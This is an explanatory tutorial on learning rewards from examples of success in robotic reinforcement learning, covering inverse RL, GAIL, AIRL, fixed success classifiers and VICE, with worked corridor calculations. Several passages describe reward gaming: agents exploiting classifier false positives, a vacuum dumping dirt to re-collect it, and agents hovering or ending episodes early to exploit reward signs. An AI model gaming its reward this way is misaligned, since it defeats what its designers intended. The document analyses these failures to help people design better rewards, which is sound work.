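# Learning reward functions from examples of success: the earlier algorithms and how they compare

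## Rewards, policies and examples of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. An engineer usually writes the formula that computes the reward. For many tasks, especially those a robot sees through a camera, this formula is hard to write, but a picture of the finished task is easy to take. A family of algorithms therefore infers the reward from examples, such as images of an open drawer or full recordings of someone opening it.

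### States, actions and value

A state is a description of the world at one moment, such as the joint angles of a robot arm or the image from its camera. In each state the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state, by laws that the agent usually does not know in advance. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time t is the sum of all rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

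G = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps but only 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does better by finishing sooner. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy.

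A corridor of ten cells illustrates these terms. The agent starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 10. It can step left or right, and a step against either end wall leaves it where it is. Let the reward be 1 for every step that begins in cell 10 and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9. For the policy that always steps right, cell 10 has the value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, cell 9 has the value 9, and the value falls by 10% with each further cell, to about 3.9 in cell 1. The reward is the same in the first nine cells, so the agent can't tell from it which way to go. It could tell from the values, which rise toward cell 10, but it has to learn them first, and an agent that steps left or right at random takes 90 steps on average to reach cell 10 for the first time. For this reason, practitioners often add reward shaping, which is extra reward that rises as the agent nears success and guides it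 before it has ever succeeded.

Agents commonly learn values by temporal-difference learning. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm shifts its estimate of V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′). The estimate for cell 9 therefore depends on the one for cell 10, the estimate for cell 8 on the one for cell 9, and so on back to the start. Many algorithms keep a separate estimate for each action in each state, written Q(s,a), so that the agent can take the action with the highest Q.

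On-policy algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy chose, so they can't reuse experience once the policy changes. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from the actions of earlier versions of the policy, or from another source, such as a person steering the robot. They keep past steps in a store called the replay buffer and draw their training batches from it. This greatly reduces the amount of practice a physical robot needs. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained robot arms off-policy with one to four hours of practice per task, and warned that the millions of steps an on-policy predecessor needed might be impractical outside simulation. When the reward is learned, the reward for an old step can change whenever the reward model does, so their algorithm stores steps without rewards and computes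 the reward each time it draws a step from the buffer.

### Why the formula is hard to write

A program can read the agent's position in the corridor directly, but no single pixel value in a camera image gives the position of a cup. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical hand-written reward for a simulated robot arm that pushes an object to a target: minus the distance from object to target, minus a fifth of the distance from object to arm. Both distances are available in the simulator. A real robot with a camera usually does not have the object's position, and without it the reward cannot be computed.

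Engineers get around this by adding sensors. Singh and colleagues list thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to detect whether a door has opened. Each new task needs its own equipment, and the robot cannot train anywhere that lacks it. The alternative is to build a separate vision program that finds the object first, but learning from pixels was supposed to replace such hand-built programs.

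Some goals are hard to measure even with good sensors. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a program can compute the distance between objects from their positions, whereas cleanliness requires some other kind of evidence. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) gives the further example of whether a door is sufficiently shut. Even a formula that an engineer can write and a robot can compute may reward the wrong thing. Fu and colleagues repeat the textbook case of a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for picking up dirt, and so can earn more reward by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. In January 2026, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues) still described the usual choice for real robots as human labelling or brittle hand-written objectives.

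People can often tell at a glance whether a task is done, but they cannot judge every state, because a single training run on a robot produces tens or hundreds of thousands of them. They can reasonably provide a modest number of examples of success before training starts.

### What a success example contains

A success example is a state, often a single image, in which the task is already done. A demonstration is a sequence of states, usually with the actions, that leads from the start to the finish. Fu and colleagues describe the difference as showing what the outcome is versus showing how to reach it.

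This difference affects who can supply the data. To give a demonstration, a person must be able to do the task by steering the robot remotely or moving its arm by hand. Success examples are much easier to supply. A person can use two hands even if the robot has one gripper, find pictures on the internet, or, if they are bad at the task, pick out the few moments when it happened to work. For a simulated task of clearing an object off a table, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, even made the success examples by deleting the object from the scene, which no robot could do.

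The disadvantage of success examples is that the agent has to discover the whole route by itself. In the corridor task, a demonstration would show the agent passing through cells 2, 3 and 4, and so would show that it should move right. Five success examples, all in cell 10, show only where it should end up.

A single goal state is the special case of one success example. The usual reward is 1 when the agent's state equals the goal and 0 otherwise, which works badly if success can look many different ways. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with a reaching task in which the object's size changed at random between attempts. Because the agent could not resize the object, it could never reproduce any of its example images and had to learn a more general notion of reaching the object.

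Rewards can also be learned from preferences. A person picks the better of two attempts, and an algorithm fits a reward that agrees with these choices. Comparisons can convey partial progress, which success examples cannot, but choosing the better of two failures does not show what a finished task looks like. Singh and colleagues point out that comparisons are hardest at the start of training, when all attempts may be equally bad. They report that one earlier preference method needed about a thousand answers from people and tens of millions of steps, even in simulation.

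### What success examples leave open

Let e = 1 if the task is done in the current state, and e = 0 if it is not. All these methods rely, in one form or another, on p(e=1|s), the probability that the task is done given that the state is s. It is a probability because the state may not show whether the task is done. For example, an image can show a door that looks shut without showing whether the latch caught. Fu and colleagues treat e as an event that the agent should bring about, and stress that the agent never has to observe the event, because an estimate of its probability is enough. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, does not have to be told that the room is clean. They use the logarithm of p(e=1|s) as the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues maximize the discounted probability of future success, and show that this amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with p(e=1|s) itself as the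 reward.

Can success examples supply this number? The probability of being in state s and having succeeded factors in two ways:

p(s, e=1) = p(e=1|s) p(s) = p(s|e=1) p(e=1)

Dividing by p(s) gives Bayes' rule:

p(e=1|s) = p(s|e=1) p(e=1) / p(s)

All the terms on the right describe the person who collected the examples. The first, p(s|e=1), is how often state s appears among that person's successes, and the examples are samples from this distribution. The second, p(e=1), is the person's overall success rate. It is unknown, but it is the same for every state, so it does not affect the ranking of states. The third, p(s), is how often the person was in state s at all, including during failures. It varies from state to state, so it does affect the ranking, and it cannot be estimated from successes alone.

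Suppose that a user wants objects put away and supplies 100 images of success, 80 with the object on a high shelf and 20 with it on a low one. The state records only which shelf the object is on, not the details that determine whether it is standing firmly or about to fall, and so whether it is properly put away. If the user tried the high shelf 160 times and the low shelf 20 times, the success rates are 50% and 100%, and the low shelf is the better choice. If the user tried the high shelf 80 times and the low shelf 200 times, the rates are 100% and 10%, and the high shelf is much better. The 100 images are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which shelf is better. More images of the same kind would only give a more exact estimate of the 80:20 split.

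Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that any method that learns from success examples must assume something about p(s). The common choice is to assume that the user visited states as often as they occur in the agent's own stored experience. They read earlier methods as relying on this assumption without stating it. It amounts to assuming that the user and agent have the same abilities. In their example of how this fails, a person tidying up mostly uses the shelf at eye level, while a robot mostly handles the ones near the floor. The robot would infer that high shelves are more satisfactory, though they may be much harder for it to reach. The other choice they consider is to prepare for the least favourable p(s).

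How much this matters depends on the task. If every state is either a certain success or a certain failure, as in the corridor, any state that appears among the examples has p(e=1|s) = 1, whatever p(s) was. This assumes that the state contains enough information to determine success. The assumption also helps less with images, because two camera images are almost never identical and the algorithm still has to determine which new ones are similar enough to the examples to count as successes.

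Records of failure would remove the ambiguity. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of eventual success directly, by training on a robot's own attempts, each labelled at the end as a success or a failure. If 80 successes are known to come from 160 attempts, the success rate is 50%. However, someone or something must judge every attempt, and existing datasets seldom include enough of these judgments. Lee and colleagues found that Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of about a million robot demonstrations, contains so few failures that they had to create some by pairing videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them off early.

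### What a classifier measures

Most methods for success examples begin by training a classifier, a model that outputs a number c(s) between 0 and 1. The success examples serve as positives. For a second class the algorithm needs other states, here called the reference set, which it treats as negatives. Write q(s) for how often state s occurs in that set. With equally many examples of each class, the standard training loss (cross-entropy) contributes, at each state s, an amount proportional to

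−p(s|e=1) log c(s) − q(s) log(1 − c(s))

Setting the derivative with respect to c(s) to zero gives the best possible output:

c(s) = p(s|e=1) / (p(s|e=1) + q(s)), and so c(s) / (1 − c(s)) = p(s|e=1) / q(s)

The odds that the classifier assigns are a ratio of two densities. Statisticians use this fact well outside robotics, for instance to compare simulated data with a reference sample in *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026), which adds that unequal classes call for a correction to the odds. Eysenbach and colleagues insert Bayes' rule into the ratio and get

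p(s|e=1) / q(s) = p(e=1|s) × p(s) / (p(e=1) q(s))

If q equals p, meaning the reference set has the same distribution as the states the user visited, p and q cancel and the odds are proportional to the wanted p(e=1|s). For any other q, the reward also contains the factor p(s)/q(s), which favours states that the user visited often but that are rare in the reference set. The shelf images show the size of this effect, because every row has the same positives, 80 high and 20 low, and only the reference set changes.

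| Source of the reference set | Share high / low | Odds for the high shelf | Odds for the low shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the user's attempts, if 160 high and 20 low | 89% / 11% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| All the user's attempts, if 80 high and 200 low | 29% / 71% | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| Equal numbers from each shelf | 50% / 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| A robot that mostly handles low shelves | 10% / 90% | 8.0 | 0.22 |

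The first two rows recover the true comparisons, 1 to 2 and 10 to 1. Drawing negatives from the robot's own experience makes the high shelf look 36 times as good as the low one, even if the user succeeded on the low shelf every time. So the choice of negatives determines what the reward means. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was unclear how to sample negatives correctly for plain success classifiers.

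The formula also describes a perfect classifier with unlimited data. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical evidence that ratios estimated by classifiers can be badly biased when the two samples differ in size or hardly overlap. Both conditions are normal here, because there are few examples of success and an untrained agent rarely comes near them.

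The corridor shows each problem. Suppose a classifier is trained with the five success examples in cell 10 as positives and 500 reference states, spread evenly over the ten cells, as negatives. Cell 10 then holds 5 positives and 50 negatives, so a classifier that fits the counts outputs 5/55, or 0.09, for the only cell where the task is done. Weighting the two classes equally raises this output to 0.91 but leaves the other nine cells at 0.

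Now suppose the reference set comes from a few random steps that never got past cell 4. Cells 1 to 4 contain only negatives and cell 10 only positives, so the classifier can separate its training data perfectly. In cells 5 to 9 both densities are zero, so the ratio is 0/0 and the reward is whatever the network happens to output for states it never saw in training. If that output is as high in cells 7 and 8 as in cell 10, an agent stepping back and forth between cells 7 and 8 gains nothing by continuing to cell 10.

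## Demonstrations and fixed classifiers, up to 2018

Before 2018, researchers had two main ways to learn a reward from examples. They could collect demonstrations and look for a reward, or directly for a policy, that accounted for them. Or they could collect states labelled as successes and failures, train a success classifier once, and use its output as the reward. Most of the differences in how these methods fail arise because the demonstration methods came to rely on a discriminator that changes along with the agent, while the success classifier stays fixed.

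### Rewards that explain a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour assumed to be optimal and looks for the reward that it maximises. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the main difficulty, which is that many rewards fit any given policy. Suppose an expert in the corridor always steps right. A reward of 1 in cell 10 fits this behaviour, and so does a reward equal to the cell number. A reward of 1 in cell 10 and 0.5 in cell 5 also fits, since with γ = 0.9 turning back for the 0.5 never gives a higher return. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

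To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb, which was to pick the one under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe an objective that adds up, over all states, the gap between the expert's action and the others. A cap on the reward keeps the gap finite, and a penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. The result is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. It yields one answer, but not necessarily the reward the expert had in mind.

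Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect expert with a probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions. If every action has a certain outcome, a trajectory τ has the probability

p(τ) ∝ exp(total reward of τ)

A trajectory with one more unit of reward is then e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. The algorithm adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each update raises the reward along the demonstrated trajectories and lowers it along those that are likely under the current reward, and the updates stop when the increases and decreases cancel out.

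To find which trajectories are likely under the current reward, the algorithm has to work out how an agent would behave under that reward, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attributed the heavy computation of many such methods to this inner loop. The maximum-entropy assumption determines which behaviour follows from a reward, but the older ambiguity remains because several rewards can still lead to the same behaviour.

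### GAIL: matching behaviour instead of finding the reward

If the goal is only a competent policy, the exact reward may not matter. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. It relied on a reward built as a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, and Ho and Ermon removed this restriction. They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure:

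ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) × Σ γᵗ P(state at time t is s)

The occupancy measure of a policy π is a discounted count of how often π is in state s and takes action a. Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward, produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The reward serves only to enforce this match, so an algorithm can match the occupancy measures directly.

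With a limited number of demonstrations, an exact match is the wrong target, because the agent would have to avoid every state and action that happened not to be in the recordings. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, known as GAIL, reduces a smoother measure of mismatch, which it estimates with a discriminator D. The policy minimises, and the discriminator maximises,

E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

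Here D(s,a) is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the demonstrations, H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets the weight of that term. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so that their D is high for the agent's own behaviour.) For a given policy the best discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_expert(s,a) / (ρ_expert(s,a) + ρ_agent(s,a))

This is the density ratio that any balanced classifier learns, with the agent's current behaviour as the reference set. With this D, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical.

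Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy. The agent gathers new experience, and the discriminator takes a training step to better distinguish it from the demonstrations. The policy then takes a step to increase its reward, −log(1 − D), with a limit on how much it can change at once. Because the discriminator always trains on recent behaviour, if the agent starts to exploit one of the discriminator's mistakes, that behaviour soon appears among the negative examples.

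Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies they had trained on the true reward. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. They compared it with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state and tends to fail when small errors take the agent into unfamiliar states. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size. On one reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

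GAIL needs few demonstrations but many steps of interaction with the environment. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that 200 recorded steps from four demonstrations were enough for most of these tasks, but that the agent might need 25 million steps of its own. Their version learns off-policy and needed about a tenth as many steps on average. Its discriminator compares the expert's steps with everything in the replay buffer, which mixes steps from all earlier policies. In principle, the old steps need reweighting to represent the current policy, but they found that training worked well without it.

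GAIL also does not produce a reusable reward. Once the agent matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and a new agent cannot learn the task from a constant reward.

### AIRL: a reward that survives training

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest between policy and discriminator but gave the discriminator a fixed form:

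D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

The network learns only f. The program can compute the other term, π(a|s), which is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s) after substituting the formula for D. Over a whole trajectory, the agent therefore maximises the sum of f plus a bonus for unpredictable actions. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward. The algorithm is called AIRL.

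At convergence the policy equals the expert's and D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But here D can be 0.5 only if exp(f) = π(a|s), so f does not become flat. It becomes the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, and for an expert who is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense this equals the advantage:

f(s,a) = log π_expert(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage compares the value of taking action a with the value of the state. It is a valid reward, but it depends on how the training environment works. In the corridor, f would favour the action "right" in every cell and would not mark cell 10 as the goal. If someone swapped the controls so that "right" moved the agent left, an agent trained on f would walk away from cell 10.

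This is the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, in a more specific form. For any function Φ, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so demonstrations cannot reveal whether the learned reward contains such a term. Fu, Luo and Levine gave the term a network of its own:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They proved that when g depends only on the state, at convergence g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value function plus a constant. g is therefore the part to keep as the learned reward.

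The proof needs strong assumptions. The true reward must depend only on the state, and the environment must be deterministic. The expert must be optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, and training must reach the optimum. The environment must also be decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and decomposability requires a chain of links between every pair of states. The corridor meets this condition only because a step against an end wall leaves the agent where it is. Cell 1 can then lead to cell 1 or cell 2, which links the odd cells to the even ones. Without such a link, g could be off by one constant in the odd cells and by another in the even cells. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the result for a reward that depends only on the state.

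The experiments partly support this. Fu, Luo and Levine learned a reward in one environment and trained a new policy on it in a changed one. In a maze whose walls had moved, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. For a four-legged robot with two disabled legs, a policy trained on that reward scored 130, which was better than the −59 of GAIL's old policy but less than half the 316 from training on the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also lower scores when the environment stays the same. In a simulated running task, state-only AIRL scored 892, against 1,840 for AIRL with an unrestricted reward and 1,643 for GAIL, probably because the usual reward for running includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action.

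The restriction matters less for success examples, because whether a drawer is open depends only on the state. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still describes AIRL's reward formula as a standard method that tolerates imperfect demonstrations but needs some extra computation.

### The sign of the reward

GAIL and AIRL turn D into a reward by different formulas, all of which increase with D. Kostrikov and colleagues showed that the choice of formula matters a great deal when episodes can end. Most implementations give zero reward after an episode ends, so an agent does better by ending the episode if the rewards for continuing are negative, and by prolonging it if they are positive.

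| Reward | Sign | Effect when an episode can end |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | always positive | the agent gains by staying alive |
| log D | always negative | the agent gains by ending the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either, but mostly negative early in training | the agent may learn to end the episode early |

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A discriminator trained to convergence on these two trajectories gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2 and D = 2/3 for the move to the goal. The reward −log(1 − D) is therefore 0.69 for the first and 1.10 for the second. The step back, which the expert never takes, has a reward of about zero. With γ = 0.99, the detour has a higher return (2.44) than the expert's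 route (1.78). For the expert's route to have the higher return, the reward for moving from 1 to 2 would have to be below 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, but it is 63%.

The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues ran GAIL on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so the reward was a constant 0.69 per step. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, because it earned more by staying upright. GAIL's good results on tasks of this kind may therefore be partly due to the reward being positive, regardless of what the discriminator has learned.

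The bias hurts the agent on tasks that reward speed. Kostrikov and colleagues had a simulated arm reach for a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the agent failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

This matters especially when an episode ends on success. Suppose the corridor agent receives a reward for each cell it enters, the episode ends when it enters cell 10, and D is 0.5 in cells 8 and 9 and 0.9 in cell 10. Under −log(1 − D) with γ = 0.9, the agent gets 2.3 once for entering cell 10, but it gets 0.69 per step for moving back and forth between cells 8 and 9 forever, a discounted total of 6.9. It therefore does best by never finishing, although cell 10 has the highest score. Under log D, moving back and forth gives a total of −6.9 and entering cell 10 gives −0.1, so the agent goes straight to cell 10. But if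 the corridor also had a pit that ended the episode, an agent far from cell 10 might jump into it to stop the penalties.

If episodes never end, the problem disappears, since adding a constant to every reward adds the same amount to every return. Kostrikov and colleagues get a similar effect by having the agent enter an absorbing state, which it never leaves, when an episode ends. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as for any other. If D stays at 0.9 after cell 10, finishing is worth 2.3 per step for ever, or 23 in total after discounting, and the agent no longer gains by hovering. With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. One possible weakness is that the absorbing state looks the same however the episode ended. Where both success and failure end episodes, the discriminator can distinguish them only by the last ordinary steps.

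### A success classifier trained once

The fixed classifier is a much simpler idea, which Singh and colleagues summarise in two steps. First, the user provides states labelled as successes or failures, and a classifier is trained on them. Then reinforcement learning runs with log p(e=1|s) as the reward, while the classifier stays fixed. Rewards in the replay buffer therefore remain valid, and a person can test the classifier on new images before the robot moves.

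The logarithm can provide some reward shaping. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by only 0.009, but their logarithms differ by 2.3, so an agent far from success can still tell which state is better. Singh and colleagues observe that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the agent approaches the goal. But the logarithm also magnifies meaningless differences. The logarithms of 0.000001 and 0.00001 also differ by 2.3, yet training does little to make either output accurate, because both are almost perfect answers for a failed state.

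The reward log p(e=1|s) is never positive, so it has the same bias as log D. It suits episodes that end only on success. If an episode can also end in failure, for example when the robot knocks the object off the table, the agent may learn to fail quickly. Using p(e=1|s) itself as the reward reverses the bias and encourages the agent to hover near success.

Fu and colleagues cited two studies as examples of such classifiers, one of grasping and one of narrated videos. The studies' labels came from very different sources, and neither study fits the recipe exactly.

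In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a Baxter robot label its own grasp attempts. The robot picked a point on a cluttered table and a gripper angle, tried to grasp, lifted, and used its force sensor to check whether it was holding anything. It made about 50,000 attempts in 700 hours. People only switched the robot on and put objects on the table. Pinto and Gupta avoided human labels because people tend to mark the handle of a cup and ignore other places where a gripper would hold, so an unmarked spot is not necessarily a failure.

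Their classifier takes the image around a point and estimates the chance of a successful grasp at each of 18 angles. The robot uses it to score many candidate grasps and carries out the best one, so each attempt is a single decision. The classifier does not serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, and the sensor shows immediately after each attempt whether the grasp succeeded. The robot lifted unfamiliar objects in 66% of attempts.

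The classifier was not strictly fixed either. After training on about 40,000 random attempts, of which 8% succeeded, it trained on another 7,300 attempts in which the robot favoured high-scoring grasps. Of these new attempts, 62% failed. The failure rate was high because successful grasps are rare, even though the classifier was 77% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures. If it is right on 77% of both successes and failures, and 8% of random grasps succeed, then only about 23% of the grasps it classifies as successes actually succeed. The failures were useful for training. Pinto and Gupta report that 2,000 of the new attempts improved accuracy more than 20,000 random ones.

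*Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki, 2018) labelled video frames automatically by their position within an action. A person wearing a camera moved household objects and described each action aloud, for instance putting an orange in a bowl. Speech recognition was used to split the video into actions. The last few frames of each action were positive examples and the first few were negative. This assumes that the described arrangement was absent at the start and complete at the end. Fourteen videos were enough, but the system's detectors had already been trained to recognise objects and spatial relations on large collections of labelled images.

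The choice of negatives seems to have determined whether the classifier worked. Tung and colleagues tested it on four relations (in, behind, left and right). Average accuracy was 92% with the early video frames as negatives, but 50%, the same as guessing, with random negatives from a collection of still images. The early frames show the same two objects in the wrong arrangement, so the classifier can separate the classes only by the arrangement. The source of the images changed along with the kind of negative, which may explain part of the difference.

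Tung and colleagues then used the classifier to train a simulated arm to put objects in containers. With object positions as input, the policy succeeded in 88% of trials on familiar objects, compared with 96% for a policy trained on the true reward. On unfamiliar objects, the rates were 50% and 78%. A policy that worked from pixels did equally well with either reward on familiar objects, and better with the learned reward on unfamiliar ones. A yes-or-no reward alone could not train policies for episodes longer than two steps. To get these results, the system also searched simulated arrangements for the one that the classifier rated highest, and rewarded the arm for bringing the object closer to it.

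### Why an agent may exploit a fixed classifier

Fu and colleagues warned in 2018 that an agent can exploit a classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. Singh and colleagues argue that this happens because the policy, in seeking states with high scores, leaves the states that the classifier trained on. It then reaches new states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes, and the agent settles there instead of doing the task. They conclude that only a set of negatives covering the entire state space can prevent this. Some steps in this argument are better supported than others.

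Reinforcement learning trains the policy to seek high scores, so the agent can exploit a classifier's errors even if the classifier is accurate on average over a test set. If a robot can reach 100,000 distinct failed states and the classifier labels 99.9% of them correctly, 100 false positives remain, and the agent needs to find only one to be rewarded for failing. False negatives may slow learning or hide some ways of succeeding, but they do less harm in this respect because the agent is not rewarded for reaching them.

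Whether the agent leaves the classifier's training distribution depends on where the negative examples came from. If they came from an untrained policy, leaving is almost unavoidable, because random actions rarely succeed at a task that takes much learning, and a useful policy therefore has to reach states that the random one did not. If they came from competent attempts that narrowly failed, the agent may stay in states similar to those in the training data for most of its training.

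The least certain claim is that the agent will find false positives in unfamiliar states, since the output there may happen to be suitably low. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe reward delusion, in which a learned reward is accurate on the labelled states but far too high in a large region beyond them. The agent can exploit this error only if such a region exists, the agent can reach it, and staying there yields more reward than going on to real success.

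False positives can meet the last condition without scoring as high as a real success. Take the corridor again, with log p(e=1|s) as the reward, γ = 0.9 and no end to the episode. Let the classifier give 0.99 in cell 10, which is correct, and 0.01 in cell 9, which is also correct. Let it wrongly give the same high score c in cells 7 and 8. An agent in cell 8 can step back and forth between 7 and 8 for a return of 10 log c, or it can cross cell 9 and stay in cell 10 for a return of

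log c + 0.9 log 0.01 + 8.1 log 0.99

Staying is better whenever c is above about 0.63. The agent therefore stops short of the goal even if the goal scores 0.99 and the false positives score only 0.7, because crossing a single low-scoring cell loses more reward than the higher score adds. Limited exploration makes this worse, because an agent that has never reached cell 10 cannot compare its score with those of the false positives.

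Negative examples need to cover only the failed states that the agent might come to prefer, not the whole state space. A false positive does no harm if the agent cannot reach it, or if staying there yields less reward than finishing the task. But nobody knows in advance which states need negatives, because that depends on the classifier's errors and on what the agent learns to do. With images, full coverage is impossible anyway. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, so the classifier has to generalise from a tiny share of the images it could encounter.

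Even a classifier trained on negatives from every region can misclassify a nearly shut door, because such states lie close to the successes and the training data may contain few of them. If the image doesn't show whether the task succeeded, as with the door latch, more negatives cannot resolve the uncertainty.

So the risk is serious, but how serious depends on the task. Fu and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2018, and their results fit this reading. A fixed classifier coped with a simple maze but failed on two harder tasks.

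### When a fixed classifier is adequate

A fixed classifier is safest when the agent has little room to search. In the grasping study, each attempt was a single choice, and a wrong choice resulted in one failed grasp. In the container task, an episode had five steps with four possible moves each, so the arm could follow at most 1,024 sequences of moves from any starting position. The part of the classifier that judged the arrangement also received only the positions and sizes of the two objects in the image, so lighting and background could affect it only through the object detectors. A policy that controls seven joints for hundreds of steps, with a reward computed from raw pixels, has far more ways to produce a misleading image.

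The negative examples should also resemble the failures of a partly trained agent. For placing a cup on a coaster, images of a cup beside the coaster, or tipped over on it, help more than images of an empty table. The early frames in Tung and colleagues' videos and the favoured grasps in Pinto and Gupta's study supplied failures of this kind. Someone who can list and photograph the likely near misses may not need anything more elaborate.

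A classifier that is accurate enough to measure success rates can also be unsuitable as a reward. If it wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts by a policy trained without it, the measured success rate will be at most two percentage points too high. If a policy is trained with the classifier as its reward, this error rate can grow, because training favours whatever the classifier accepts, including failures.

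The most direct way to test the classifier is to train a policy with it and have a person look at the states where the policy scores highest. Any that are not real successes are negatives that the training set lacked, and the user can add them and retrain the classifier. If they are all real successes, the classifier was adequate for that agent in that environment, though longer training or a new camera position could still expose an error.

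## VICE (2018), which uses the agent's own states as failures

Fu and colleagues introduced variational inverse control with events (VICE) to try to stop agents from exploiting success classifiers. VICE retrains the classifier throughout reinforcement learning, using the agent's latest states as negative examples. It uses the discriminator from AIRL but trains it on success examples instead of demonstrations, and Eysenbach and colleagues even call VICE and AIRL the same algorithm. What VICE adds is mostly theory, which starts from a different idea of what a reward is and explains why success examples can be enough.

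### Rewards as probabilities

The idea comes from a line of work known as control as inference, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out as a tutorial. Give every time step a yes-or-no variable, and let the reward fix the probability that it is "yes":

p(yes | s,a) = exp(r(s,a))

A reward of 0 then means a probability of 1, −1 means 0.37 and −5 means 0.007. Rewards above 0 would give probabilities above 1, but if the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting it from all of them prevents this.

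Given that the variable is "yes" at every step, Bayes' rule assigns each trajectory a probability proportional to its chance of occurring under the environment's dynamics, multiplied by exp(total reward). When each action has only one possible outcome, this is the distribution that Ziebart and colleagues assumed for their demonstrators. The same calculation gives the policy, which is the probability of each action given the current state and given that the variable is "yes" from that step on.

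An algorithm can compute this policy by working back from the last step. Let Q(s,a) be the logarithm of the probability that all remaining variables are "yes" after action a in state s. The value of a state combines its actions:

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

The sum runs over the actions, and V acts as a soft maximum of their Q-values. If one action has Q = 0 and the other has Q = −10, V is almost exactly 0, the higher of the two. If both have Q = 0, V is 0.69, so a state with two good actions is worth slightly more than a state with one. Using this V gives maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which AIRL also uses.

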